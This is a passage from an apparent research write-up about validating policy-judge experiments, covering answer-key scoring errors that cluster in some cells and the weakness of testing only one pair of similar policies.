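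Scoring against known answers can also produce more errors in some cells than in others. Wang checked 300 answers that judges had accepted but the scoring program had marked wrong. The program had made a mistake on 17 of them, 12 of which came from a single combination of policy and judge. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, one dataset's answer key rejected 37% to 39% of the answers that a more careful check counted as right. Mistakes like these could produce an interaction by themselves, so someone should check a sample from every cell by hand.

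Finally, using two policies tests only one pair. Unrelated models already share many of their mistakes, so an interaction near zero might only mean that A and B were too alike. Before training, researchers could measure how often the two policies choose the same wrong answer, and repeat the best-of-n test, which takes little compute, with several pairs. If a policy's own concepts matter, the interaction should be larger for pairs whose mistakes overlap less.
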